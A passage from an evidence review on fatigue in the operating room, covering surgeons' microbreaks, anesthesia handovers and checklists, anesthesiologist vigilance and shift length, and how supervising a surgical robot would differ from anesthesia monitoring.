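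The researchers recorded 64 stressful events in operations with breaks and 91 in those without. They counted an event only when the surgeon's heart rate jumped suddenly and there was also a problem, such as bleeding or a lost view. Surgeons who took breaks may therefore have had fewer problems, or they may have had just as many but stayed calmer.

The other evidence on focus is surgeons' opinions. Hallbeck and colleagues report that focus improved or did not change for 88% of surgeons. Koshy and colleagues report that it improved for 34%, stayed the same for 53% and got worse for 12%, so most surgeons noticed no improvement. Nearly three quarters also said the exercises distracted them to some degree, although the typical disruption rating was only 2 out of 10.

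### Why surgeons' own ratings are weak evidence

Surgeons know whether they have taken a break, and those who volunteer for a study of breaks may expect to feel better after one. This expectation can affect what they report even if the breaks do nothing. Researchers have to rely on self-reports for pain, but they can test attention and skill directly.

Surgeons' impressions of breaks don't always match their measured performance. In the experiment by Bonsch and colleagues, 81% of participants thought resting had improved their physical performance, and 62% thought stretching had. Their measured performance was no better with either.

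Erestam, Bock and colleagues (2021), in *The perceived benefit of intraoperative stress modifiers for surgeons*, found a similar mismatch. Seventeen surgeons and residents performed simulated operations, some with a three-minute pause and a sugary drink. Fourteen of the 16 who gave an opinion felt more alert after the pause, and nine thought it had helped them handle problems. Yet cortisol, heart rate and anxiety scores did not differ significantly. Cortisol was 8% lower with the pause (95% confidence interval 28% lower to 18% higher).

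The surgeons could still be right, because the researchers measured stress, not alertness. The interval also includes a benefit as large as the one in Hannover.

### Accuracy

Only one of three trials that tested manual accuracy after real operations found a benefit from short breaks. In that trial, described by Koshy and colleagues, sixteen surgeons paused for 20 seconds every 20 minutes to stretch the neck and shoulders. After the operation, they cut out a star with surgical scissors to test their accuracy. They made about seven times as many errors when they had operated without the pauses.

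Such a large effect from 20-second pauses would be remarkable and needs confirmation. The order of the sessions was not random, and nobody has established that cutting out a star reflects how well a person operates. Another of the three trials found no effect on performance in a mobile phone maze game, but it included only two surgeons and short operations. Heierli and colleagues suggest that breaks matter more in long, complex operations, and note that a trial during appendix removals also found no benefit.

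In Bonsch and colleagues' simulator study, participants had to guide an instrument along a wire without touching the wire. They got faster over the 90 minutes, but breaks made no significant difference to their speed or accuracy. None of these studies scored how well the surgeon operated on a patient.

### Operating time and patients

The finding that breaks don't lengthen operations is uncertain. In three of the five trials that measured operating time, the operations with and without breaks were not matched, so easier cases among the operations with breaks could have hidden time that the breaks added.

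In the Hannover trial, operations averaged 176 minutes with breaks and 180 without, after correction for the complexity of each procedure. An operation of that length would include about 25 minutes of scheduled rest, so if the breaks added no time, the surgeons must have worked faster between them. But a rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference anywhere from about 31 minutes shorter with breaks to 23 minutes longer. The breaks could therefore have added nearly all of the 25 minutes without the trial detecting it.

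Evidence about patients is scarcer still. Each group in Hannover had two complications after surgery and two conversions to open surgery, too few for a useful comparison. *Work Breaks during Minimally Invasive Surgery in Children* (2012) gives physiological measurements for 26 patients in each group. Blood gases and temperature did not differ significantly. When surgeons took breaks, infants under a year old produced more urine, and their hearts pumped more blood during long operations. These benefits probably came from letting out the gas, which can press on blood vessels and kidneys, rather than from resting the surgeon.

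### Remembering to stop

Surgeons forget to take breaks. In two of the trials in Heierli and colleagues' review, surgeons relied on the rest of the team to remind them. At the four centres, 87% of surgeons said they wanted to keep using the stretches, but they may not follow through. In a later study, only 6 of 14 surgeons used a stretching routine on their own even once in the two months after trying it. The most common reason the others gave was forgetting.

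Habit and training also discourage breaks. Adrian Park, who led the four-centre study, told Orthopedics This Week that "we are trained to work until we finish the job". Having a nurse time the breaks is therefore likely to work better than relying on surgeons to remember them, provided the surgeon can postpone a break at a critical moment. Surgeons may also resist frequent breaks. The Hannover surgeons gave their most disturbing break a slightly higher score than their most welcome one, although the difference was not significant.

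### Longer rests, naps and caffeine

*The Surgical Teams’ Perception of the Effects of a Routine Intraoperative Pause* (Erestam, Angenete and Derwinger, 2016) describes a routine for bowel operations lasting four to six hours or more at a Swedish hospital. Every two hours, the surgeon had a drink and a mental break of one or two minutes. Every four hours, the surgeon took a longer pause for a snack or quick lunch. The surgeon could leave the room only if the patient was fully stable, and the rest of the team, normally including a second surgeon, stayed.

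A year later, the researchers surveyed the staff. Of the 15 surgeons who replied, seven said a pause had changed their view of the anatomy and nine said it had changed their surgical strategy. Stepping back may let a surgeon notice a mistaken assumption, which stretching alone would not do. But the survey didn't measure patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether these changes helped. Nearly all the surgeons thought that pauses made surgery safer, compared with 39% of the circulating nurses, who work outside the sterile field. Operations averaged 310 minutes before the routine was introduced and 328 minutes afterward, a difference that could be due to chance.

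In the nine-hour cancer operation at the start of this account, the heated perfusion would be a natural time for a longer rest, as long as another surgeon could respond to a problem. Between operations, Mayo Clinic recommends stretches that take less than five minutes. Any rest may help for a short while. Hospital physicians studied over 115 workdays felt less tired in the half hour after a break than in the hour before it, but taking more breaks did not slow the build-up of fatigue over the shift.

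Breaks relieve the effects of continuous work but can't replace lost sleep, though a nap can replace a little of it. For the surgeon called in at 2 a.m. who has a scheduled operation at 8 a.m., a half-hour nap before the scheduled operation would lower sleep pressure in the two-process model from 0.51 to 0.45, roughly its level two hours earlier. The surgeon would then need some time to wake up fully before operating, because grogginess can follow a nap, an effect the model leaves out. Regular naps protected the volunteers' reaction times, but the volunteers were not surgeons and were making up for a week of short nights rather than one broken night.

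Caffeine can make a tired person more alert for a few hours, but it doesn't replace sleep and may make it harder to sleep at the next opportunity. None of the ten microbreak trials tested naps or caffeine, so they don't show whether either would help a surgeon after a night on call.

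## Is it safer to hand over a long operation or to carry on?

Handing over from one anesthesiologist to another during a planned daytime operation seems to be about as safe as having the first carry on. It is unknown whether the same is true for surgeons, who rarely hand over an operation. No published study appears to have compared patients whose lead surgeon changed partway through with similar patients whose surgeon stayed.

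A handover brings in a fresher clinician, who may also notice something the first one missed but who knows less about the patient. An anesthesiologist who has looked after someone for five hours has seen how the blood pressure responds to each drug, and may not have written all of that down. Handing over is safer only if tiredness would do more harm during the rest of the operation than the lost knowledge would. A handover is more likely to help with four hours left than with 20 minutes left, when there is little to gain and little time to make up for a poor start.

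### Complete handovers and short reliefs

In a complete handover, the first clinician leaves and does not return. In a short relief, a colleague covers for a meal or a rest until the first clinician comes back, so the patient is without that clinician's knowledge only for a while.

*Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2016) examined anesthesia handovers and short breaks in 140,754 American patients. Handovers made no significant difference to the odds of death or major complications (odds ratio 0.96). The odds were slightly lower with short breaks (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.98). Rest may not be the reason, because an anesthesiologist is unlikely to take a break while the patient is unstable.

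### The warning from Ontario

Lawson Health Research Institute's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes* describes a 2018 study of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In 5,941 of the operations (1.9%), one anesthesiologist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After adjustment for the type and length of surgery, its urgency and the patient's illnesses, the difference was 6.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1). If the handovers caused this difference, they harmed about one in 15 of the patients who had one.

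In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied 102,156 heart operations in the same province. Of the patients whose anesthesiologist changed, 6.9% died within 30 days, compared with 2.2% of the others. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them similar in recorded characteristics, the death rates were 4.2% and 2.2%, with a hazard ratio of 1.89 (interval 1.41 to 2.54).

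The second study only partly confirms the first. Both used the same billing code to identify handovers, and they must include many of the same heart patients because their dates overlap.

### The HandiCAP trial

*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports HandiCAP, a randomised trial at 12 German centres. The patients had serious illnesses besides the condition that needed surgery, and were having major operations expected to last at least two hours. The researchers assigned 908 patients to a complete handover and 909 to keep the same anesthesiologist, and 1,772 patients completed the trial. Anesthesia lasted a median of 267 minutes, and the first handover came after a median of 144 minutes.

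| Outcome within 30 days | Handover | No handover | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, readmission or serious complication | 30% | 33% | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
| Death | 2.1% | 3.4% | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) |
| Readmission | 13% | 16% | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) |
| Serious complication | 22% | 22% | 0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial's main outcome closely resembles the one in the 2018 Ontario study. The trial's interval rules out an increase anywhere near 6.8 points, but not a benefit or a small harm of up to 1.9 points.

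### Why did the cohorts find harm?

Long and difficult operations are more likely to outlast an anesthesiologist's shift. In the 2018 study, operations with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 minutes for the others. Urgent or emergency cases made up 42% of operations with a handover and 27% of the rest. In the heart study, 15% of patients with a handover had emergency surgery, compared with 5% of those without one. As in the studies of long operations, adjustment may not remove all the distortion these differences cause.

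The complications in the 2018 study suggest that some distortion remained. After adjustment, patients with a handover were 1.85 times as likely to have a major disruption of the surgical wound and 2.39 times as likely to need an unplanned return to the operating room. A change of anesthesiologist is unlikely to be the main cause of a wound coming apart, and a difficult operation is a more obvious explanation.

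Sun and colleagues found higher mortality with handovers only when surgery began during regular working hours. An operation that starts on a weekday morning usually has to overrun before the anesthesiologist goes home, while one that starts in the evening may reach a shift change even if it goes smoothly. This fits the idea that trouble during surgery leads to handovers. But a fresh anesthesiologist may also help more at night, when the first one is more tired, and that could offset any harm from lost information.

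The American study *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* reports that complications or death followed 9.4% of operations with no change of resident or nurse anesthetist and 21.2% of those with three or more changes. After adjustment, each change raised the odds by only 7%. Three changes at that rate would raise a risk of 9.4% to about 11.3%, so most of the apparent harm came from differences between the operations. HandiCAP's results don't rule out an effect this small, since their interval allows for odds up to 10% higher with a handover.

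The trial's handovers may also have been safer than ordinary ones. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led HandiCAP, none of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on. A supervising anesthesiologist, responsible for three or four rooms, could have provided some continuity. The trial included no operations at night or on weekends, when staff may be more tired and have less help.

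A daytime anesthesiologist who leaves after 144 minutes may not be very tired, so HandiCAP mainly tested the harm from losing information. It provides less evidence about the benefit of relieving someone who is exhausted, for example near the end of a long shift.

### Later evidence on anesthesia handovers

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of intraoperative anesthesia handover on major adverse cardiovascular events*, studied 6,962 planned chest operations at a hospital in Beijing. They matched 2,165 patients who had a handover with 2,165 who did not. Heart attacks and other major cardiac events followed 10.4% of the operations with a handover and 8.4% of those without (relative risk 1.24, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.50). Lung complications were equally common in both groups, and two patients in each group died of cardiac causes.

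At this hospital, senior anesthesiologists usually handed over between 4 and 5 p.m. if they expected the operation to continue past 6 p.m. Zhang and colleagues matched patients on the length of surgery but apparently not on its starting time. The handover group therefore probably had more operations that ran into the evening, and some of the extra risk may come from other things that change in the evening.

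Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined 13 cohort studies with HandiCAP. They report that handovers raised the risk of death or complications by 44% (interval 23% to 69%), based on the eight studies that measured the two as a single outcome.

That figure of 1.44 can't be the average of the eight studies' adjusted ratios, because seven were between 0.89 and 1.23 and the eighth was itself 1.44. Zou and colleagues describe their result as adjusted, but they may have pooled unadjusted rates for some studies. The individual results suggest a much smaller average effect, and several studies found no significant harm.

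### What happens when the surgeon changes?

The anesthesia results may not apply to surgeons. An anesthesiologist who takes over can see the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and past drug doses on a screen, but a surgeon who takes over has to learn where the tissue is fragile, which structures the first surgeon has already identified and which repairs need checking. Surgeons learn much of this by handling the tissue, so a surgeon taking over from a robot would also lack this knowledge.

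In the nine-hour cancer operation, for example, the first surgeon may remember that removing a tumour deposit left a thin spot in the bowel wall. A replacement who doesn't know about it might not check it before closing. But someone who hasn't spent hours on the dissection may more easily recognise that the remaining disease can't be removed safely.

Hospitals may also discourage surgeons from handing over. Zhang and colleagues report that their hospital did not allow surgeons to hand over, even though it had introduced anesthesia handovers to limit working hours. Most research on surgeons' handovers concerns other settings. *Daily handover in surgery*, for instance, reviews how surgical teams pass on information about patients between shifts, not how one surgeon takes over from another during an operation.

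Overlapping surgery does involve a planned change of hands, but the senior surgeon leaves to operate on another patient and not to rest.

### Two surgeons from the start

When two attending surgeons are present from the beginning, one can rest or leave and the other can continue without a full handover, because both know the case. Most of the evidence on such teams comes from spinal surgery and concerns speed and complications more than fatigue.

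*Single- versus Dual-Attending Surgeon Approach for Spine Deformity* is a meta-analysis of ten studies with 953 patients. In the matched comparisons, operations with one attending surgeon took 94 minutes longer than those with two. The risk of complications was 2.93 times as high with one surgeon, but the confidence interval was wide (1.12 to 7.66), so the true difference could be small.

Two small matched studies, each with 24 patients per group, also favour two surgeons:

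- In *Optimizing Surgery for Idiopathic Scoliosis*, two young attending surgeons took 232 minutes to correct a curved spine, while one senior surgeon took 327. Average blood loss was 421 millilitres with two surgeons and 989 with one. The surgeons also used different combinations of hooks and screws, so some of the difference may come from technique.
- Physician's Weekly describes a study of spinal tumour surgery in which operations took 601 minutes with two attending surgeons and 683 with one. Blood loss was about half as great with two (956 millilitres against 1,780).

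Two surgeons may have saved much of the time by operating on different parts of the spine at once, in which case neither was resting. If both stayed throughout the tumour operations, each still worked for ten hours, and the hospital used about 1,200 minutes of attending time per patient instead of 683. Taking turns would give each surgeon more rest but would probably save less time.

Reconstructive surgeons have found similar time savings. *Building Complex Autologous Breast Reconstruction Program* reports on operations that rebuild the breast with tissue from the patient's abdomen. Surgeons had worked alone in 72% of the hospital's earlier reconstructions. When two surgeons began to share every case, the average time fell from 638 minutes to 516. The team was also trying to become more efficient, so the second surgeon may not account for the whole reduction.

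Other hospitals also made several changes at once. In *Positive Effects of Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS)*, Knutsson, Capek and colleagues (2025) evaluated two-surgeon scoliosis operations that their hospital had introduced together with a new recovery programme, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. *Optimising the unilateral DIEP flap breast reconstruction* compares two surgeons in the Netherlands with one in Britain, but the Dutch hospital had also reorganised the whole procedure to save time.

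A second surgeon doesn't always make an operation faster. In *Operation time and outcomes in distal radius fracture fixation*, repairing a broken wrist took 101 minutes with two surgeons and 89 with one. When the researchers excluded the least experienced surgeons, the gap was still about 11 minutes but no longer statistically significant. Two people have little room to work on a wrist at once, and some of the extra time may have been spent teaching.

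Surgeons can also split a very long operation into two sessions on different days. The same surgeon can then rest without handing over, but the patient needs anesthesia twice. *Short-term clinical outcomes in single-stage vs. two-stage corrective surgery* mentions surgeon fatigue as one reason for splitting long spinal operations, but calls the evidence on this approach insufficient.

### Do handover checklists help?

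Checklists help anesthesiologists pass on more information. *An electronic checklist improves transfer and retention of critical information* (2015) reports on 69 observed handovers during operations, 39 with a checklist and 30 without. Outgoing anesthesiologists mentioned possible areas of concern in 92% of handovers with the checklist and 57% without it. With the checklist, 97% of incoming anesthesiologists knew afterwards which muscle relaxant the patient had received, compared with 63% without it. They were introduced to the rest of the team in 51% of handovers with the checklist and 3% without it.

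Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*, tested how well information is passed on when a patient is handed over several times. Anesthesiology residents passed on a fictional spinal surgery case in 32 chains of two to four residents, each ending with a handover to a faculty member. Half of the chains used an electronic handover tool and the rest relied on memory. After each handover, the researchers quizzed the person who had just passed on the case on 25 important facts and scored the answers out of 50.

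Scores fell by about 4 points with each handover, and the tool did not significantly slow this loss. But it raised scores by nearly 7 points overall and prevented the worst failures. In 7 of the 16 chains without the tool, at least one person scored lower than anyone who had used it.

Part of the tool's benefit may have come from refreshing the outgoing clinician's memory. The first person in each chain had studied the case beforehand and received no handover, but those with the tool averaged 35.5 points, compared with 26.7 for those without it. Those with the tool had just used it to brief the next person when they answered the questions. The test also measured only memory, but an anesthesiologist in a real operation can look up many of the same facts in the record.

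The evidence that checklists protect patients is weaker. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) describes a study of more than 120,000 operations at one American hospital between 2016 and 2021. After the hospital began promoting an electronic handover tool in 2019, use of the tool rose from about 30% to 90% of handovers, while the extra risk linked to handovers fell.

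Other changes in care over those years could have contributed. Yaster, Schwartz and Heitmiller, in *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs*, praise the result but quote the researchers' warnings that the decline in risk was modest and that the study can't prove the tool caused it. The researchers also counted the tool as used whenever staff activated it, without checking how well they handed over. HandiCAP found no significant harm from handovers without a standard protocol, so a checklist may help little where staff already hand over well.

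Operating room nurses and technicians also change shifts during long operations. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* observed 120 handovers at two teaching hospitals. With a checklist, the staff who pass instruments to the surgeon left 12.1% of the information out of the surgical report, down from 19.5%. Circulating staff left out 14.1%, down from 16.8%.

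A checklist for surgeons would need to cover different things, such as what remains to be done, which structures are at risk and which repairs need rechecking. The outgoing surgeon could also point these out in the patient before leaving, ideally during a pause when nothing is bleeding. This would take longer than reading from a screen, but it could pass on some of what the record leaves out.

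## How well do anesthesiologists stay alert through hours of monitoring?

Anesthesiologists seem to stay reasonably alert during routine operations of two or three hours, even when some of them read or browse the internet. There is much less evidence about longer periods of monitoring, or about how quickly they notice real emergencies, which are too rare to study in the same way.

### A long watch between two busy periods

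A general anesthetic begins with induction, when the anesthesiologist puts the patient to sleep and usually inserts a breathing tube. During the next phase, maintenance, the surgeon operates and the anesthesiologist mostly monitors a stable patient. The last phase is emergence, when the anesthesiologist turns off the anesthetic drugs and gives pure oxygen as the patient wakes. In a study of 319 planned operations at an American academic hospital, induction took about 15 minutes, maintenance usually one to three hours, and emergence about 12 minutes.

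Weinger, Reddy and Slagle measured heart rate and workload during 24 anesthetics (*Multiple Measures of Anesthesia Workload During Teaching and Nonteaching Cases*, 2004). Both were higher during induction and emergence than during maintenance, which can be very quiet. In earlier studies cited by Slagle and Weinger (*Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, 2009), periods with no visible clinical task took up as much as 40% of routine operations.

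No other established clinical job comes as close to watching for rare trouble. "Vigilance" is even the motto of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, according to APSF's *Fatigue & the Practice of Anesthesiology*. (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, an American organisation.)

In the 319 operations, staff spent about 13% of the time looking at the patient monitors. *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring* reports a share of about 31% in simulated cases, some of them emergencies. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* cites studies in which anesthesiologists looked at the monitors for one or two seconds at a time. Between glances, they rely on sounds, the patient and what is happening in the operation.

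### How quickly do they notice a signal?

Slagle and Weinger tested vigilance in 172 real operations at two teaching hospitals in San Diego. An observer switched on a red light near the monitors at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes, and the person giving the anesthetic spoke or raised a hand when they noticed it. The average response took just under 30 seconds.

People responded more slowly when they were busy. In another experiment, residents watching for an abnormal value on the monitor were less vigilant during induction and emergence than during maintenance. They often looked at the screen several times before noticing the value. Teaching a trainee also slowed responses to the light during induction and emergence, according to *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction*. Passive fatigue would produce the opposite pattern, with the slowest responses during maintenance,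 when there is less to do.

However, these experiments are an easy test of sustained attention. Participants were expecting the light, which came on four to eight times an hour, whereas a breathing tube may come loose once in hundreds of operations, without warning. The light also had no clinical meaning. An APSF grant report describes research in which residents' responses to a meaningless display and to a false blood pressure reading followed different patterns, and suggests that clinically relevant signals may measure vigilance better.

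The results also reveal little about how alertness changes with time on task. In the 319 operations, responses to a similar light were about a quarter faster in longer operations than in shorter ones, but this may only be because induction and emergence, when responses are slow, take up a smaller share of a long operation. To find a vigilance decrement, researchers would have to compare the same person's responses in the second and fifth hours of maintenance.

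### Reading and browsing

Slagle and Weinger mainly studied whether reading makes anesthesia staff less vigilant. Staff read during 35% of the operations, only in the maintenance phase, and in those operations they spent a quarter of that phase reading. They noticed a light used to test their vigilance as quickly when reading as when they weren't.

That doesn't prove reading is harmless, because staff chose to read when they had little else to do. People with a lighter workload should notice the light sooner, so if readers were no faster, reading may have cancelled out that advantage.

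In the later study of 319 operations, staff did something unrelated to work in 54% of cases, most often browsing the internet for personal reasons. These distractions took up about 2% of the time, and most lasted a few seconds. After adjustment, responses to the light were 27% slower in operations without distractions than in those with them (95% confidence interval 7% to 49%). Distraction may relieve boredom, but staff also have less time to browse when a patient is difficult. The operations without distractions do seem to have been harder, since something out of the ordinary happened in 71% of them, compared with 52% of the others.

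Experts who reviewed the recordings found three events that coincided with a distraction. None of the distractions caused the event, but one probably delayed its detection. A resident was looking up the next patient's record while the current patient's heart rate fell to 38 beats a minute. The heart-rhythm alarm was off, and the resident reacted only when a second alarm sounded.

Computer logs provide a larger but less direct test. *Intraoperative Non-record-keeping usage of anesthesia information management system workstations* (2012) analysed 1,061 operations, in which staff used the computer for something other than the anesthetic record for a median of 14 minutes. This use did not make patients' blood pressure or heart rate less stable. But stable readings don't show that someone was watching, since most patients stay stable for a few minutes without help. The logs also couldn't record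 other distractions, as the editorial *Internet Use during Anesthesia Care* (2012) points out.

Brief distractions that a person can drop at once seem to do little harm in quiet periods and may even help. In a four-hour experiment, operators of unmanned vehicles had about one target an hour to handle and were distracted 45% of the time. The best performers were also distracted for much of the session, but they kept switching their attention back to the task. A video game or an absorbing novel would probably be harder to drop.

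### Monitoring without sleep

Estimates of how many anesthesia staff are fatigued range from 17% to 84%, according to OpenAnesthesia, partly because studies use different methods. In *The impact of 24-h shift on cardiac anesthesia fellows*, 18 anesthesiologists at a Chinese heart hospital slept little during 24-hour shifts and were sleepier at the end.

In the experiment closest to a long watch without sleep, twelve anesthesia residents each looked after a simulated patient for four hours on two mornings. Before one session, they had been awake for at least 25 hours. Before the other, they had started work at 10 a.m. for four days, so they slept over two hours more a night than usual. When sleep-deprived, they looked less alert on video and showed more sleeping behaviour. They also responded more slowly to all three types of test signal, although the difference was statistically significant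 for only one type.

The residents' clinical management did not differ significantly between the sessions. But the experiment had only twelve residents and two clinical events per session, so it could have missed a substantial decline. In Arzalier-Daret, Buléon and Bocca's *Effect of sleep deprivation after a night shift duty* (2018), trainees did worse in simulated emergencies after a night shift. The observers who scored them didn't know which trainees were tired, so this is fairly good evidence that sleep loss can impair the ability to respond to a crisis as well as to detect one.

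### From blaming people to monitoring patients

Researchers began to study anesthesia accidents systematically in the 1970s. *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) collected 359 preventable incidents from interviews with 47 anesthesiologists at one hospital. Human error was involved in 82% and equipment failure in 14%. The most common incident was a breathing circuit coming apart. Others included accidental changes in gas flow and mixed-up syringes.

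According to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*, at least a third of the incidents involved mental errors by people who were perfectly vigilant. For example, an anesthesiologist can notice falling blood pressure immediately and still treat the wrong cause.

Harvard's anesthesia department adopted compulsory minimum monitoring standards for its teaching hospitals in 1985. Questions from the hospitals' malpractice insurer had led the department to review its practices, according to Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) in *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* reports that staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986.

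Two devices made it easier to spot breathing problems early. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The national standards encouraged its use at first and required it from 1989, as APSF's *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* explains. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which drops sharply if the breathing tube is in the wrong place or comes loose. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the standards suggested measuring carbon dioxide and might later require it.

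### Did monitoring make anesthesia safer?

Deaths caused by anesthesia became much rarer during the late twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from monitoring. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* looked for studies of how monitoring affected patients' outcomes and found only two that met its criteria.

One of the two studies covers more than a million anesthetics at Harvard's hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Anesthesia was the sole cause of 11 major accidents, only one of which happened after the hospitals adopted the monitoring standards. With so few accidents, the drop could be due to chance. If about a quarter of the anesthetics came after the standards and the risk never changed, there would still be a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one accident in that period. Drugs, equipment and training were also improving, which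 could account for some of the drop.

The other study is a Danish trial that randomly assigned 20,802 patients to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often with the device, so it reveals problems that people miss. Trials have not shown that using it reduces deaths or complications after surgery. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) note in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* that few randomised trials exist. Cochrane, which published their review, adds that the trials took place where care was already good and that the device might help more elsewhere.

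Even the Danish trial, with 20,802 patients, was far too small to test whether oximetry prevents rare disasters. At Harvard's rate of about 11 accidents per million anesthetics, we would expect fewer than one accident in a group that size. Monitoring probably did save lives, since it quickly reveals some of the most common dangerous errors, but we can't tell how many from either study.

### What false alarms cost

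According to *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, frequent monitor alarms can cause the same alert fatigue that researchers suspect in colonoscopy. Staff may also switch an alarm off, as someone had done before the resident missed the falling heart rate.

The rarer an emergency is, the more false alarms there are for every real one. Suppose an emergency happens once in 500 hours of anesthesia, and its alarm always detects it but also sounds falsely twice an hour. The alarm will sound falsely about 1,000 times for each real emergency. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but might delay the real alarm.

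Better displays might help. *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies* describes an animated figure that represents the patient's vital signs. In computer-based tests, clinicians using the figure took in more of the vital signs and found the task less demanding. These tests don't show whether it would keep someone alert hours into an operation.

### Supervising several rooms

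In the United States, one anesthesiologist often supervises several operations at once while a nurse anesthetist or resident stays in each room. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) drew on the records of 866,453 patients at 23 hospitals and analysed 578,815 of them. Death or a major complication within 30 days followed:

- 5.06% of operations when the anesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations on average
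- 5.25% when the average was more than two and up to three
- 5.75% when it was more than three and up to four.

The adjusted odds were 15% higher in the busiest group than in the least busy of these three (interval 9% to 21%). If the workload caused the whole difference, it harmed about one patient in every 145. Matching made the groups similar in recorded characteristics, but hospitals that assign each anesthesiologist more rooms may differ in other ways. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that covering four rooms should be reserved for situations where it seems safe. If anesthesiologists already work that way, the busiest group could have had easier cases, which would hide some of the harm.

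The result is relevant to a surgeon supervising several robots, but it doesn't measure vigilance. Someone else was watching each patient throughout, so the extra risk may have come from the anesthesiologist being in another room when the person watching needed help.

### Sixteen hours of work

Attending anesthesiologists in the United States have no legal limit on their hours, and their shifts can last 24 hours or longer, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lange Schichten in der Anästhesiologie könnten Patientensicherheit gefährden* (2026). ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) describes a 2026 study that compared 1,711 anesthesiologists with themselves across 1,648,720 procedures. In 11,556 of these, the anesthesiologist had already worked continuously for at least 16 hours when the procedure began.

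The main outcome was death in hospital or a major complication. After adjustment, it followed 12.1% of procedures during these long work periods and 12.0% of the others (difference 0.1 percentage points, interval −0.4 to 0.5). Death alone was more common after procedures during long work periods, at 1.3% compared with 1.0% (difference 0.3 points, interval 0.1 to 0.5).

Mortality was a secondary outcome, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The researchers tested at least eight outcomes, and the p-value for deaths was 0.009. If long hours had no effect and the eight outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one result that strong. But death is the outcome that matters most and the one hospitals are least likely to misrecord, so the finding justifies another study designed to test it.

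The two results don't necessarily conflict. The main outcome counted each patient once, so a complication that became fatal would raise the death rate without changing the combined rate. This could happen if tired anesthesiologists were slower to rescue patients who already had complications, or if their patients were sicker in ways the records didn't show.

The increase is probably too large for fatigue to explain all of it. An extra 0.3 percentage points is 3,000 deaths per million procedures, more than 250 times the rate of major accidents in the Harvard study. The Harvard figure excludes cases where anesthesia only contributed to the harm, but the gap is still very large.

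The pattern across shift lengths is also odd, because harm from fatigue should grow with longer hours. With a threshold of 12 hours instead of 16, the main outcome was 1.1 points more common during long work periods (interval 0.8 to 1.5). With a threshold of 20 hours, there was no difference, although that group was smaller and its result less precise. An anesthesiologist who starts at 7 a.m. reaches 12 hours in the evening, when cases tend to be more urgent. The researchers adjusted for starting hour and emergencies, but those categories may not capture every difference.

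### How watching a robot would differ

Anesthesia is an imperfect guide to robotic surgery because anesthesiologists do more than watch, while a surgeon supervising a robot might have far less to do. In the 319 operations, manual tasks took up roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Staff also adjusted drugs and kept records, which gave them reasons to check on the patient.

Taking away one of these tasks doesn't necessarily make anesthetists less vigilant. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* cites research in which they were just as vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the record. But automation can fail unnoticed. In another study, electronic records often had gaps of ten minutes or more between blood pressure readings. When one hospital's electronic system broke down for a week, researchers found no such gaps in 500 paper records. Staff may have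 measured more regularly when they had to write the numbers down, or they may have filled in missing values from memory.

Anesthesiologists also have numbers to watch. A heart rate of 38 is an obvious warning, and a machine can sound an alarm at a set threshold. A surgeon watching a robot dissect would have to recognise from the image that it was about to cut in the wrong place, perhaps before any vital sign changed. The surgeon would also have to react faster, because a delay of half a minute may be acceptable when reconnecting a breathing tube but would be too long to stop a cut.

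Finally, anesthesiologists train for a job centered on monitoring, and they take direct control of the patient's breathing at the start and end of most general anesthetics, which gives them regular practice at the skills they need in an emergency. Surgeons train mainly to operate, and those who supervised rather than performed most of their operations would get less practice at the skills they need to take over.

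## Can a surgeon's fatigue be measured in the operating room?

No one can yet measure a surgeon's fatigue in the operating room well enough to decide whether the surgeon should stop operating. A reaction-time test can detect sleep loss, but surgeons have to put down their instruments to take it. Sensors that work during an operation mostly track stress or mental workload, and researchers have tested them on only a few surgeons.

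| Measure | What it records | When a surgeon could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness scale | The surgeon's own rating | Before or after operating, or in a pause |
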